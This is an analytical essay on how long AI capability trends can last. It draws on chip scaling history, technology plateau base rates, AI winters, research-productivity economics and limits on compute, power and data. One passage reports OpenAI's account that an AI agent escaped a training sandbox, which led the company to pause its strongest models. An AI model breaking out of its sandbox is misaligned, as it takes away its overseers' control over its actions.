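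Transistor counts grew much more than clock speeds after 2004. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors on 12 square millimetres and ran at 740 kilohertz. Its Pentium 4 of 2004 had 125 million transistors on 112 square millimetres and ran at up to 3.8 gigahertz. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres. For clock speed, a desktop processor is a better comparison with the Pentium 4 than an AI chip is, and the fastest desktop processor from 2024 reached 6.2 gigahertz.

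| Quantity | Doubling time, 1971 to 2004 | Doubling time since 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 2.1 years | 1.9 years |
| Transistors per square millimetre | 2.6 years | 2.8 years |
| Clock speed | 2.7 years | 28 years |

A forecaster who extended all three lines from 2004 would have been about right on the first two. For the third, they would have predicted more than 600 gigahertz by 2024, about a hundred times too high.

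Clock speeds stalled because of the end of Dennard scaling, a rule that the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues published in 1974. A transistor's power use is roughly proportional to its capacitance, times the square of its voltage, times its clock frequency:

$$P \propto C V^2 f$$

If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor of *κ* and lower its voltage by the same factor, its capacitance also falls by a factor of *κ*, and it can switch *κ* times as fast. Its power use, which is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × switching frequency, falls by a factor of *κ*². Since *κ*² times as many transistors now fit in the same area, the chip gives off as much heat per square millimetre as before. This let engineers make chips denser and faster for decades without making them hotter.

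In the mid-2000s engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when they are switched off. With the voltage fixed, a transistor that is *κ* times smaller and *κ* times faster uses as much power as the old one, so doubling the density doubles the heat. Manufacturers stopped raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors to put more processors on each chip. The speed of a single processor on ordinary programs had been growing by about 50% a year, but by the late 2010s it was growing by only a few percent a year.

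This slowdown was severe for programs that have to run one step after another, but it was no great obstacle for AI, because developers can divide the training of a neural network among thousands of processors working at once. Someone who predicted in 2004 that "computers will keep getting faster at the same rate" would have been roughly right about work that can be divided this way, but badly wrong about step-by-step programs.

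As happened with chips, some AI trends could stall while others continue. Training compute, scores on checkable programming tasks and performance in ordinary jobs have all been rising, but a forecast that one will keep rising doesn't imply that the others will. An engineer who knew why chip voltages had to stop falling could have predicted which chip trend would stall.

### Technologies with long records

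The 53 technologies are not a random sample. Farmer and Lafond chose series mainly because the data were available, and people are more likely to collect decades of figures on a technology that keeps improving and stays on the market. Lafond and colleagues, who used nearly the same data, took most of it from published studies of falling costs and warn that the sample is strongly biased.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs had not fallen significantly. One was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year over the period covered. Dropping such technologies is reasonable if the question is whether improving technologies will keep improving, but the test for falling costs used each technology's full record, including the years being forecast. A technology that improved for a decade and then stalled for two could have been dropped, even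 though a forecaster at the end of the first decade would have counted it as improving. This probably makes the results somewhat too favourable to the view that progress continues.

Most of the series also say little about rapid exponential growth. About three-quarters of the 53 are chemicals and metals, whose costs typically fell by 5% to 10% a year. At 7% a year, a cost halves only about twice in 20 years. METR's time horizon has doubled more than 15 times since 2019. In the whole data set, the cost of only four technologies halved more than ten times:

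| Technology | Years of data | Approximate number of halvings |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 27 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 37 | 23 |
| Hard disks | 20 | 16 |
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 15 |

Some limits depend on how much a quantity has grown, not on how long it has been growing. A budget that doubles every year is limited by the size of the economy much sooner than one that grows by 5% a year. The four cases show that exponential trends in technology can last a very long time. But three of them are in computer hardware, and progress in one helped the others, so they are hardly independent. A forecaster who wants a base rate for trends as fast as AI's has perhaps two cases, and both are in the data because they succeeded.

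Nearly all the series measure the cost of making a fixed thing, such as a transistor or a kilogram of plastic. The closest equivalent in AI is the price of completing a given task, which could keep falling for years without any model becoming able to do something new. The continuation argument is about the most difficult work AI can do, which is closer to what Sood and colleagues measured. Exponential forecasts did badly on those measures.

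### How far ahead continuation is a fair default

Cost records support forecasting up to about ten years ahead on the central assumption that a trend will continue, if the forecast allows for large errors. The period should be shorter for AI, because its record is short and measures ability rather than cost. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, uncertainty about the rate of progress becomes the larger source of error once a forecast extends further ahead than the record goes back. METR's record of the recent pace covered nearly three years in November 2026, so forecasts based on it reach that point in late 2029. The record of the slower pace, a doubling every seven months, goes back to 2019 and supports forecasts into the early 2030s.

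For the next year or two, continuation of the current trend is a fair default for AI, because magnetic storage is a better precedent than the light bulb, mild damping barely changes the forecast, and cost trends have seldom broken so quickly. From about three years ahead, the default should be a range that includes the recent pace, the older pace and some damping. AI would reach a horizon of one working year in September 2028 at the recent pace, in March 2030 at the recent pace with *φ* at 0.9, and in June 2030 at the older pace. With stronger damping, it would never reach that horizon. More than ten years ahead, even the cost records show progress falling behind the forecast, and they don't support forecasting that AI's horizon will keep doubling at its present rate.

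We can't estimate the probability of a long plateau from these records, because Farmer and Lafond removed the technologies that weren't improving, and Sood and colleagues tested forecasts over only five years. Lindy's law gives a probability, but it doesn't use data on any technology. Estimating the probability from data would require a count that includes the technologies that stalled.

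## How often technologies stagnate

To compute a base rate for stagnation, a forecaster first has to define the event. It could be a complete halt, or a fall in the growth rate of at least half that lasts five years or more. The next choice is the reference class. The forecaster then counts the events in that class, *n*, and adds up the years in which its technologies were improving, *Y*. Only those years count as years at risk, because a technology that has already stopped can't stop again. The yearly rate is *λ* = *n*/*Y*. If it stays constant, the chance of at least one stop within *t* years is

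$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

### A count of plateaus

The research group AI Impacts collected cases in which a technology stopped progressing in *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023). Across its eleven data series, the 23 periods of progress lasted 20 years on average and the 18 plateaus lasted 21 years.

| Series | Start of each plateau (length in years) |
|---|---|
| Fuel efficiency of farm tractors | 1940 (30) |
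| Pulling force of locomotives | 1955 (10) |
| Efficiency of steam power plants | 1933 (5), 1943 (5), 1960 (10) |
| Altitude record for crewed flight | 1935 (16), 1970 (53) |
| Land speed record | 1909 (12), 1939 (24), 1970 (27) |
| Tallest structure | 1963 (46) |
| Highest superconducting temperature | 1988 (27) |
| Particle accelerator energy | 1935 (5), 1960 (20) |
| Brightest artificial light | 1943 (17), 1976 (19) |
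| Capacity of fibre-optic cables | 1985 (5) |
| Longest bridge span | 1937 (45) |

The 23 periods of progress add up to about 460 years at risk, so the yearly rate is 18/460, or 3.9%. Progress in particle accelerators slowed in 1935 and 1960 but did not halt. If only a complete halt counts, those two cases drop out and their 25 years become years at risk. The table shows how the result changes with the definition. Its last row uses a different class, the three chip trends from 1971 (transistors per chip, transistor density and clock speed). Of these, only the clock speed trend broke.

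| Event | Events / years at risk | Yearly rate | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt or marked slowdown | 18 / 460 | 3.9% | 8% | 18% | 32% |
| Halt | 16 / 485 | 3.3% | 6% | 15% | 28% |
| Halt of 10 years or more | 13 / 485 | 2.7% | 5% | 13% | 24% |
| Halt of 20 years or more | 7 / 485 | 1.4% | 3% | 7% | 13% |
| Growth rate at least halved (chips) | 1 / 135 | 0.7% | 1% | 4% | 7% |

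All of these are well below the 22% that Lindy's law gives for two years, partly because Lindy's law covers any change in the trend, including a speed-up. AI Impacts looked for visible changes in the charts and did no statistical analysis, so it probably missed milder slowdowns. These matter for AI because if the doubling time went from 3.6 months back to seven, AGI would be delayed considerably, but most charts would still show healthy progress.

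The cases are also less independent than they look. Seven of the 18 plateaus began between 1935 and 1943, and AI Impacts notes that the Second World War changed research priorities in several of these fields.

### Choosing the class

AI Impacts picked these series to illustrate progress stopping, so their rate of stagnation is too high for technologies in general. Eight of the eleven came from its larger study of sudden jumps in progress, which covered 37 trends as of Grace (2020). If the other 29 had each improved for 40 years without a plateau, which is surely too generous, the yearly rate would fall from 3.9% to 1.1%. People remember the chip trends because they lasted, so those trends have the opposite bias.

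A reference class of all technologies would consist mostly of slow-improving ones. ITIF (2020), a technology think tank, summarised a study that used patents to estimate rates of improvement in 1,757 fields. More than 60% of them improved by less than 12.5% a year, a pace at which doubling takes about six years or longer. The fastest, a type of network software, improved by 289% a year. METR's time horizon grows tenfold a year at the recent pace. These measures aren't strictly comparable, but AI is clearly improving much faster than most technologies.

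Five years without improvement is ordinary in slow fields. Sood and colleagues estimated that the average wait between improvements exceeded five years for 11 of 25 technologies. They found that newer technologies tend to have shorter waits. A year without a better AI model would already be remarkable, so a definition of stagnation suited to slow technologies such as light bulbs would exclude a serious stall in AI.

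However, fast progress can also stop. According to AI Impacts, lasers made the brightest artificial light ten orders of magnitude brighter in the 16 years before 1976. That is a doubling about every six months, faster than METR's long-run trend and sustained for more than twice as long. The record then did not improve for 19 years.

Technologies can also jump ahead of their trends. Grace reports ten events that each added more than a century of progress at once, measured by the previous trend. A forecaster who counts only the cases where progress stopped will therefore underestimate the chance that AI advances faster than its trend.

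Before considering anything specific to AI, a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that AI progress halts is between 1% and 4% a year. The chance of a slowdown large enough to matter should be higher, but these data don't show how much higher. Knowing what caused past halts can then change the estimate substantially.

### The airspeed record

Successive types of engine made aircraft faster, but each type had a limit. A piston-engined Messerschmitt reached 755 km/h in 1939. Propellers become inefficient as their tips approach the speed of sound, so going much faster required jets. A British Gloster Meteor set the first official jet record in 1945, at 975 km/h. A turbojet uses a spinning compressor to squeeze the incoming air, but at very high speeds that air arrives so hot that the engine risks overheating. A ramjet needs no compressor because the aircraft's speed squeezes the air. The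 Lockheed SR-71, whose engines worked partly as ramjets at high speed, set a record of 3,530 km/h in 1976 that still stands.

Between 1945 and 1965, the air speed record doubled about every 11 years. Had that continued, aircraft would have been flying at orbital speed, about 28,000 km/h, by around 2000. Instead the record rose by only 6% between 1965 and 1976, and nobody has broken it in the 50 years since.

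Physics only partly explains the plateau. The rocket-powered X-15 flew at 7,274 km/h in 1967, though it doesn't count for this record because a bomber carried it into the air. Astral Codex Ten argues that forecasting the plateau would have taken knowledge of both engineering, to work out roughly where ramjets reach their limit, and economics, to predict that no country would pay for what came next.

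Most passenger aircraft fly little faster than they did in the late 1950s. IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse* notes that the Boeing 787 cruises only a few percent faster than the 707, which entered service in 1958. Concorde flew more than twice as fast, but it burned so much fuel and made so much noise that airlines bought very few, and the last one retired in 2003.

Aircraft speed stalled when making planes faster cost more than the extra speed was worth to anyone. AI progress could stall for the same reason, but only if the value of better models stops rising with their cost.

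### The AI winters

AI itself has gone through two long slumps in funding and interest, known as AI winters. People usually date the first from 1974 to 1980. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to a British research council that AI had achieved far less than its researchers had promised, and the government cut most of its support. The American defence research agency also cut its AI funding around that time.

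The second AI winter began in 1987, and people date its end anywhere from 1993 to 2000. Companies had invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply rules written down by human specialists. The systems were expensive to maintain and failed on cases the rules didn't cover. In 1987 the market collapsed for the specialised computers that ran many of them.

If the AI winters count as halts, AI has had two since the field began in 1956. Taking 2000 as the end of the second leaves 51 years in which a halt could have begun, which gives a yearly rate of 3.9%. The AI Impacts series has the same rate, but two events are far too few to make the match meaningful.

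But it isn't clear that the AI winters broke any measured trend. Computer chess, one of the few AI abilities with a long record, kept improving. In 1983, Belle became the first program to reach master level, with a rating of about 2,250. Deep Thought reached about 2,550 in 1989, two years into the second winter, and Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. If no trend broke, AI has gone 70 years without a break, and Laplace's rule gives a 1/72 chance, or 1.4%, of one in the next year.

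Chess is a favourable case because chess programs worked largely by searching through possible moves, and faster chips let them search more moves even when AI had little funding. Expert systems gained much less from faster hardware, since their main limit was the work of writing rules. The winters therefore show that a method can fail and lose its funding while progress continues elsewhere in AI. Today's models depend on expensive hardware and large research budgets, so a similar loss of funding would probably slow their progress much more than it slowed progress in chess.

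### Technologies that people chose not to pursue

People have sometimes stopped developing a technology they knew how to improve, although Harris could think of few things other than a catastrophe that would stop people from improving AI.

The power of the largest nuclear explosion rose from about 20 kilotons in 1945 to about 50 megatons in 1961, when the Soviet Union tested Tsar Bomba. That is a 2,500-fold increase in 16 years, or a doubling about every 17 months. The bomb's designers had a version with twice the power, but nobody has tested a larger bomb since. This is partly because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty in 1963 banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and partly because armed forces had less use for enormous warheads as missiles became more accurate.

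Human cloning is a clearer case of restraint. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and announced the first monkeys cloned by the same method in 2018. Mu-Ming Poo, one of the scientists behind the monkeys, said there was no technical barrier to cloning humans. Many countries have banned it, and no one is confirmed to have done it.

Eli Lifland's *My take on What We Owe the Future* (2022) gives a reason to doubt that such restraint would last under pressure. He thinks taboos are the main reason countries don't use cloning and genetic enhancement to produce more capable researchers. He expects some would try if growth seemed about to stagnate, because a country that succeeded could become a world power. AI already offers that kind of advantage, so restraint is harder to maintain for AI than it has been for cloning.

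On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for continuing to build smarter AI but limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan in which AI companies would agree on a series of capability thresholds, and a company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved.

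To measure capability, they suggest perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a text has *N* words or word fragments, and the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the one that actually came at position *i*, its perplexity is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. A lower score is better.

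Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair criticism of the text, but OpenAI has also taken more concrete action. According to the company, as reported by Constantin, an AI agent broke out of a training sandbox, and in September OpenAI suspended work on its strongest models "at a real competitive cost". So a company stopped work on its best models, at least for a time, without a war, a pandemic or an asteroid.

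One company's pause doesn't halt the field, because its competitors can carry on. This is why OpenAI, in a separate policy statement, asks for common standards that include when development should slow or stop. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have called for an international body that could slow development. Checking what a company trains in its own data centres would be harder than detecting large nuclear tests, which governments could do from far away.

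These proposals weaken Harris's claim that only a catastrophe could stop progress, but they don't refute his conclusion. His first scenario requires people to stop permanently, and the restraint on human cloning has lasted only about 30 years. The proposals also do little to delay AGI. Altman and Brockman want to limit how far AI exceeds human ability, so a system that only matched people might never reach the first threshold, unless companies lost the ability to monitor it before then.

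### Constant growth and constant effort

A technology can also slow down because each improvement takes more work than the last. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They treated growth as the product of two factors:

$$g = \alpha S$$

Here *g* is the growth rate, *S* is research effort (roughly, the number of researchers) and *α* is research productivity, or how much growth each researcher produces. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by about 7% a year. Across the American economy, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41.

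Moore's law is thus an example of constant growth but not of constant effort. The difference determines what happens if the effort stops growing. Suppose that research productivity falls as a power of the technology level *A*, so that *α* is proportional to *A*^(−*β*). Growth can then stay constant only if effort keeps increasing, at some rate *n* = *βg*₀, where *g*₀ is the constant growth rate. If effort stays fixed from time zero, growth falls as follows:

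$$g(t) = \frac{g_0}{1 + nt}$$

Growth halves after 1/*n* years. For chips, *n* was about 0.068, so with a constant number of researchers the doubling time would have gone from two years to four within about 15 years. Chips would have kept improving, but more and more slowly.

The faster effort has been growing, the sooner progress slows once that growth stops. Aschenbrenner's estimate that training compute roughly triples each year corresponds to an *n* of about 1.1. If compute were the only input and it stopped growing, the formula implies that the rate of progress would fall to half its initial level in 11 months and to a quarter in under three years. That is too pessimistic as a forecast, because better algorithms also contribute to progress and AI may increasingly do the research.

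### MacAskill's estimate of long stagnation

The philosopher William MacAskill applied this reasoning to the whole world in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. Lifland quotes him as giving a 35% chance that economic growth stagnates this century, making it the most likely of the four paths he considered.

MacAskill had two main reasons. The first is that discoveries get harder. Einstein transformed physics in 1905 while working as a patent clerk, whereas the Large Hadron Collider cost about $5 billion and needed thousands of people. MacAskill estimated that research effort had grown at least 500-fold since 1800 without making productivity grow any faster. The second, as Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) summarises it, is that people have fewer children as countries get richer, so the population will stop growing. The number of researchers would then stop growing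 just as more were needed. Crooked Timber takes MacAskill to be saying that stagnation is inevitable, but he gave it a probability of only 35%.

MacAskill also thought stagnation could last a very long time. If there were a 90% chance that it lasted a couple of centuries and a 10% chance that it lasted 10,000 years, its expected length would be over 1,000 years. Most of that average comes from the unlikely long case, as with the mean under Lindy's law.

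Lifland put the chance of stagnation at only 5%. Five forecasters, including him, gave estimates from 1% to 10%, and their combined forecast was also 5%. He accepted that research effort had grown 500-fold but doubted that official statistics captured what it produced, since they largely leave out free services such as search engines. He thought growth might really have sped up by a factor of 5 to 50, in which case research productivity would have fallen by a factor of 10 to 100 instead of 500. He also argued that a new approach makes easy discoveries available again, as happened in deep learning after GPT-3. Both points are plausible, though even a tenfold fall would mean growth depends on ever more effort.

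Much of their disagreement was about AI. MacAskill gave transformative AI about a 33% chance of arriving by 2100, and Lifland gave it 80%. If it doesn't arrive, their figures imply a 52% chance of stagnation for MacAskill and 25% for Lifland. They therefore differed by a factor of two in that case, compared with a factor of seven overall. MacAskill's 35% estimate can't be used as evidence about AI because it already depends on his forecast of AI. It is also out of date, since he later told 80,000 Hours that he had "really changed" his view and took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years.

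### From the economy to one field, and from technology to one method

Economy-wide figures average over fields that progress at very different rates. Nintil's *No great technological stagnation* finds that aircraft speed has stagnated and the cost of developing each approved drug has risen, while gene editing and solar panels have improved. These trends show no general break around 1970, when economic growth is supposed to have slowed. Crawford (2020) observes that people who believe in stagnation often say that most fields have made only modest progress "other than computing", which includes AI.

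AI's inputs have also grown much faster than the economy's. American research effort grew by about 4% a year over the period Bloom and his co-authors studied, while training compute has roughly tripled each year. Growth this fast can offset a steep fall in research productivity for a while. We can therefore infer little about AI over the next few years from the 2% a year at which rich economies typically grow. MacAskill's worry about falling birth rates concerns a much longer period.

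The argument that AI will keep improving because technology always has is equally misleading. Technology as a whole keeps improving when individual methods stall because people switch to other methods. Suppose that a field has five independent methods, each with a 32% chance of stalling within ten years, as in the first row of the table of stagnation rates. The chance that all five stall is only 0.3%, but anyone who relies on a particular one still faces a 32% chance. In lighting, incandescent bulbs rarely improved, but Sood and colleagues estimated an average wait of under four years between improvements to LEDs. A forecast of continued improvement made in 1950 would have been right for lighting as a whole but mostly wrong for the incandescent bulb.

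Harris needs only the general claim, because he set no date and his argument allows any number of changes in method. A forecaster who uses METR's chart to date AGI must assume that today's methods will keep yielding progress for a few more years, or that a replacement will arrive soon after they stall.

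## What keeps AI progress going and how long it can last

Today's methods have kept producing progress because developers have put more computing power and money into them every year. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), reports that the compute used to train leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. The cost of that compute rose 2.8-fold a year from 2015 to 2024. Chips improved, but a dollar bought only about 30% more computing each year, so most of the growth came from larger budgets.

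As with Moore's law, steady AI progress has taken ever more effort, so extending the trend means predicting that budgets will keep multiplying. If the largest training run cost $1 billion in 2026, the largest run on the same trend would cost $61 billion in 2030 and $30 trillion in 2036, roughly what the United States produces in a year. Spending can't grow like that for another decade unless AI makes the economy vastly larger. Forecasts therefore depend on when spending growth slows and how much progress in capabilities slows with it.

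### How much compute each gain takes

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. Developers measure how well it does this by its loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, so a lower loss is better. A scaling law that OpenAI published in 2020 relates the loss *L* to the training compute *C*:

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

Here *C*₀ is a constant. Because the exponent is small, cutting the loss by 10% takes (1/0.9)²⁰, or about eight, times as much compute, and cutting it by another 10% takes eight times as much again. While compute quadruples every year, each of these cuts takes about a year and a half. If developers instead enlarged their biggest run each year by the size of today's biggest run, the first cut would take seven years and the second another 60.

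Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. Toby Ord has argued that this makes scaling extraordinarily inefficient. The figure somewhat overstates the inefficiency, because no model can predict text perfectly and part of the loss will always remain. A later formula from DeepMind, known as Chinchilla, separates out that part. It implies that halving the rest takes about 90 times as much compute, if developers balance model size against the amount of data. That is far less than a million, but it is still a large increase, and each further halving multiplies the compute by about 90 again.

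The usual reply to Ord is that customers want a model that can finish their work, and a small fall in loss can make a large difference to that. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) provides figures that make this reply more precise. Until 2025, time horizons and compute both grew by a factor of three to four a year, and the paper estimates that algorithms improved by a factor of about 3.5 a year. These figures imply that with the same algorithms, the time horizon grows roughly as the square root of compute. A million times as much compute, which would halve the loss, would therefore make the horizon a thousand times longer, from 27 hours to more than 13 working years.

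Developers disagree about how closely loss tracks capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most other techniques only make use of the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict text. But in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among models anyone can download, newer ones were more capable than older ones with the same perplexity. At fixed perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did for the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If leading private models are similar, which Ivanov considers uncertain, loss does not capture about half of recent progress.

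The reply shows that scaling has been worth the money, but scaling is still expensive. Under the square-root rule, each doubling of the time horizon takes four times as much compute as the one before, unless algorithms improve.

### When the inputs could run short

Most published dates for when AI's inputs will run short are based on a 2024 analysis by Epoch AI. Hobbs and colleagues adopted its estimates in February 2026 and added one for training reasoning models.

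| Input | Recent growth per year | When it could start to limit growth |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power for a training run | 2.3-fold | Around 2030 |
| Chips, measured by training compute | More than 4-fold | Around 2030 or slightly later |
| Training data | 2.6-fold | Around 2030 or slightly later |
| Money | 2.8-fold | When returns stop justifying it |
| Compute for training models to reason | 10-fold or more | 2026 |

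Power is the firmest of these limits. Epoch AI estimates that, on the current trend, the largest training run in 2030 would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 and draw about 6 gigawatts. At the time of the estimate, all data centres in the United States drew about 20 gigawatts, and the whole country averaged 477. If the largest run's power use kept growing 2.3-fold a year after 2030, it would need the country's entire supply by about 2035. Developers can spread a run over several sites, as Google did with Gemini Ultra, but this only reduces the load on each local grid, not the total. Water is more of a local limit. Google stopped building a data centre in Chile after concerns about its water use, though newer designs recirculate their cooling water.

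AI companies have found money more easily than many people expected. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. Revenue has grown faster than the cost of training, so the companies could in principle pay for larger runs from sales. Part of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate would have risen even if neither company sped up. Eightfold growth can't last long, because it would turn $50 billion a year into more than $25 trillion in three years.

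Data looks less like a fixed limit than it did in 2024. Developers enlarge their training sets faster than people add text to the web, but they also use video, audio and synthetic data (examples that models generate). Hobbs and colleagues expect training sets to keep growing until 2030. Synthetic data works best when a computer can check the answers, so data for other tasks could run short sooner.

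### The catch-up in reinforcement learning

Reasoning training has a different limit. Reinforcement learning started as a small share of training compute, so developers can increase it faster than their total compute budgets until it uses the whole budget. OpenAI said it had used ten times as much for o3 as for o1, the predecessor it had announced a few months earlier. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a budget that quadruples every year, and grows tenfold every four months, it takes up the whole budget in ten months. After that it can grow only as fast as the budget does.

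The timing suggests that this catch-up caused much of the recent acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that Epoch's capabilities index began growing 90% faster in April 2024, around when leading companies turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that two years of doubling every three and a half months leave time horizons about ten times longer than two years of doubling every seven months. Developers therefore gained about two extra years of normal progress without increasing their compute any faster than before.

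They can't repeat this by the same means. The post also mentions Ord's view that recent gains came mainly from inference scaling, or letting a model compute for longer before it answers. If so, each gain makes the model more expensive to run, and progress should soon return to its pre-2024 rate. However, Kinniment and colleagues measured a doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026, the year in which Hobbs and colleagues thought reasoning training might reach its limit. Either reasoning training hasn't reached its limit, or another source of progress has replaced it, as the bypass principle would predict.

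### AGI by about 2030, or much later

Based on limits like these, Todd argued in 2025 that compute and the number of AI researchers would probably keep growing at recent rates until at least 2028 and perhaps 2032. After that, he argued, further increases in funding, electricity, chip production and researchers would all become difficult at about the same time. The largest technology companies can pay for a $10 billion training run out of their profits, but one ten times larger would require hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, and another tenfold increase would require trillions. AI chips were on course to use about 4% of American electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would use 40%. TSMC, the Taiwanese maker of the leading AI chips, could produce five times as many by giving up some of its phone chip production, but producing 50 times as many would be a huge challenge. The supply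 of talented researchers would also run out if their number had to double every one to three years.

Todd concluded that AI would probably either become good enough to speed up its own development by around 2030 or improve much more slowly afterwards. He thought the two outcomes were roughly equally likely, though his estimate varied between 30% and 80% from day to day. In the slower case, progress would continue, but the chance of AGI arriving in any given year would fall.

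For example, suppose AGI needs between one and twelve more tenfold increases in compute and algorithmic efficiency combined, with each number equally likely. If developers achieve one increase a year through 2030 and one every three years after that, the chance that AGI arrives is about 8% a year through 2030, or 33% in total, and 3% a year afterwards. If the range is one to 40 instead, the total chance by the end of 2030 falls to 10%, but the yearly chance still drops by two-thirds after 2030.

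A forecaster can therefore use limits on inputs to estimate when AGI is most likely to arrive, but not how likely it is to arrive by then. Todd's argument also differs from the continuation argument in that he thinks the years before 2030 matter so much partly because the trend can't last.

### Time horizons if compute slows

Whitfill and colleagues worked out how much a slowdown in compute would delay METR's trend. In their model, the time horizon *Y* depends on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, *A*. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which use compute *E*:

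$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

The number *β* describes how quickly improvements get harder to find, and *λ* how much it helps to run more experiments. If *E* grows at a steady rate, *A* soon grows at *λ*/*β* times that rate. Slower growth in compute then slows progress in two ways, by making training runs smaller than they would have been and by letting researchers run fewer experiments. Since compute and time horizons had both grown at steady rates until 2025, Whitfill and colleagues concluded that the two growth rates are proportional, so horizons would take twice as long to double if compute grew half as fast.

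They checked one part of this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. Larger models had longer horizons, and on logarithmic scales the relationship was nearly a straight line, with an R² of 0.91. It flattened somewhat for the largest models. Some of these had too little training data for their size, and correcting for this raised the R² to 0.95. They call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

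They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, which imply that its compute will grow at about the historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under these forecasts, AI reaches a horizon of one working month at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

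Time horizons have since grown faster than their forecast. The next table applies their rule to the 27-hour horizon from November 2026, assuming that compute growth halves at the end of 2028.

| Doubling time until the slowdown | Compute growth | Working year (2,000 hours) | Century of work (200,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | Continues | September 2028 | September 2030 |
| 3.6 months | Halves after 2028 | September 2028 | July 2032 |
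| 7 months | Continues | June 2030 | May 2034 |
| 7 months | Halves after 2028 | January 2032 | October 2039 |

At the recent pace, AI would reach a horizon of one working year before the slowdown began. If that is enough for AGI, limits on electricity supply in 2030 would probably have little effect on when it arrives. The slowdown would delay AGI by more than five years if progress follows the older pace and the threshold is a century of work.

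The proportional rule has already failed once, though. Time horizons began growing roughly twice as fast after 2024, even though compute didn't grow any faster. The rule could fail again after 2028, in which case a slowdown in compute might matter less than the table suggests. It also assumes that compute, rather than researchers' work, limits how fast algorithms improve. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out AI speeding up its own development without more chips.

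### Better algorithms

Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given loss about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025), which compares models by their benchmark scores instead of their loss, estimates a gain of about sixfold a year.

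The older research still credited 60% to 95% of the improvement to more compute, more data and larger models. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world at the time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ in 2023. If training compute grew fourfold each year, the largest runs would have passed 10²⁷ by the spring of 2026, so Anthropic reached the frontier with less than a tenth of the compute that the trend implied.

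OpenAI's data on pretraining also suggest rapid gains from something other than compute. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated from 13 models that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Under the 2020 scaling law, compute that had been quadrupling every year would have to grow 4⁷-fold, or about 16,000-fold, a year to produce this change by itself. Better algorithms or better data probably account for most of the acceleration. Some of it may be a catch-up after years in which OpenAI focused on reasoning, or the newer training data may be more like the code in the test. The fast period is also less than a year long.

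These rates roughly suggest that if compute stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, progress would slow greatly but not halt. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.8-fold, effective compute grows elevenfold, and on a logarithmic scale 57% of that growth comes from compute and 43% from algorithms. Without growth in compute, progress would fall to 43% of its former pace, and a doubling time of seven months would become 16. With Ho and colleagues' sixfold figure for algorithmic efficiency, it would become about 12 and a half.

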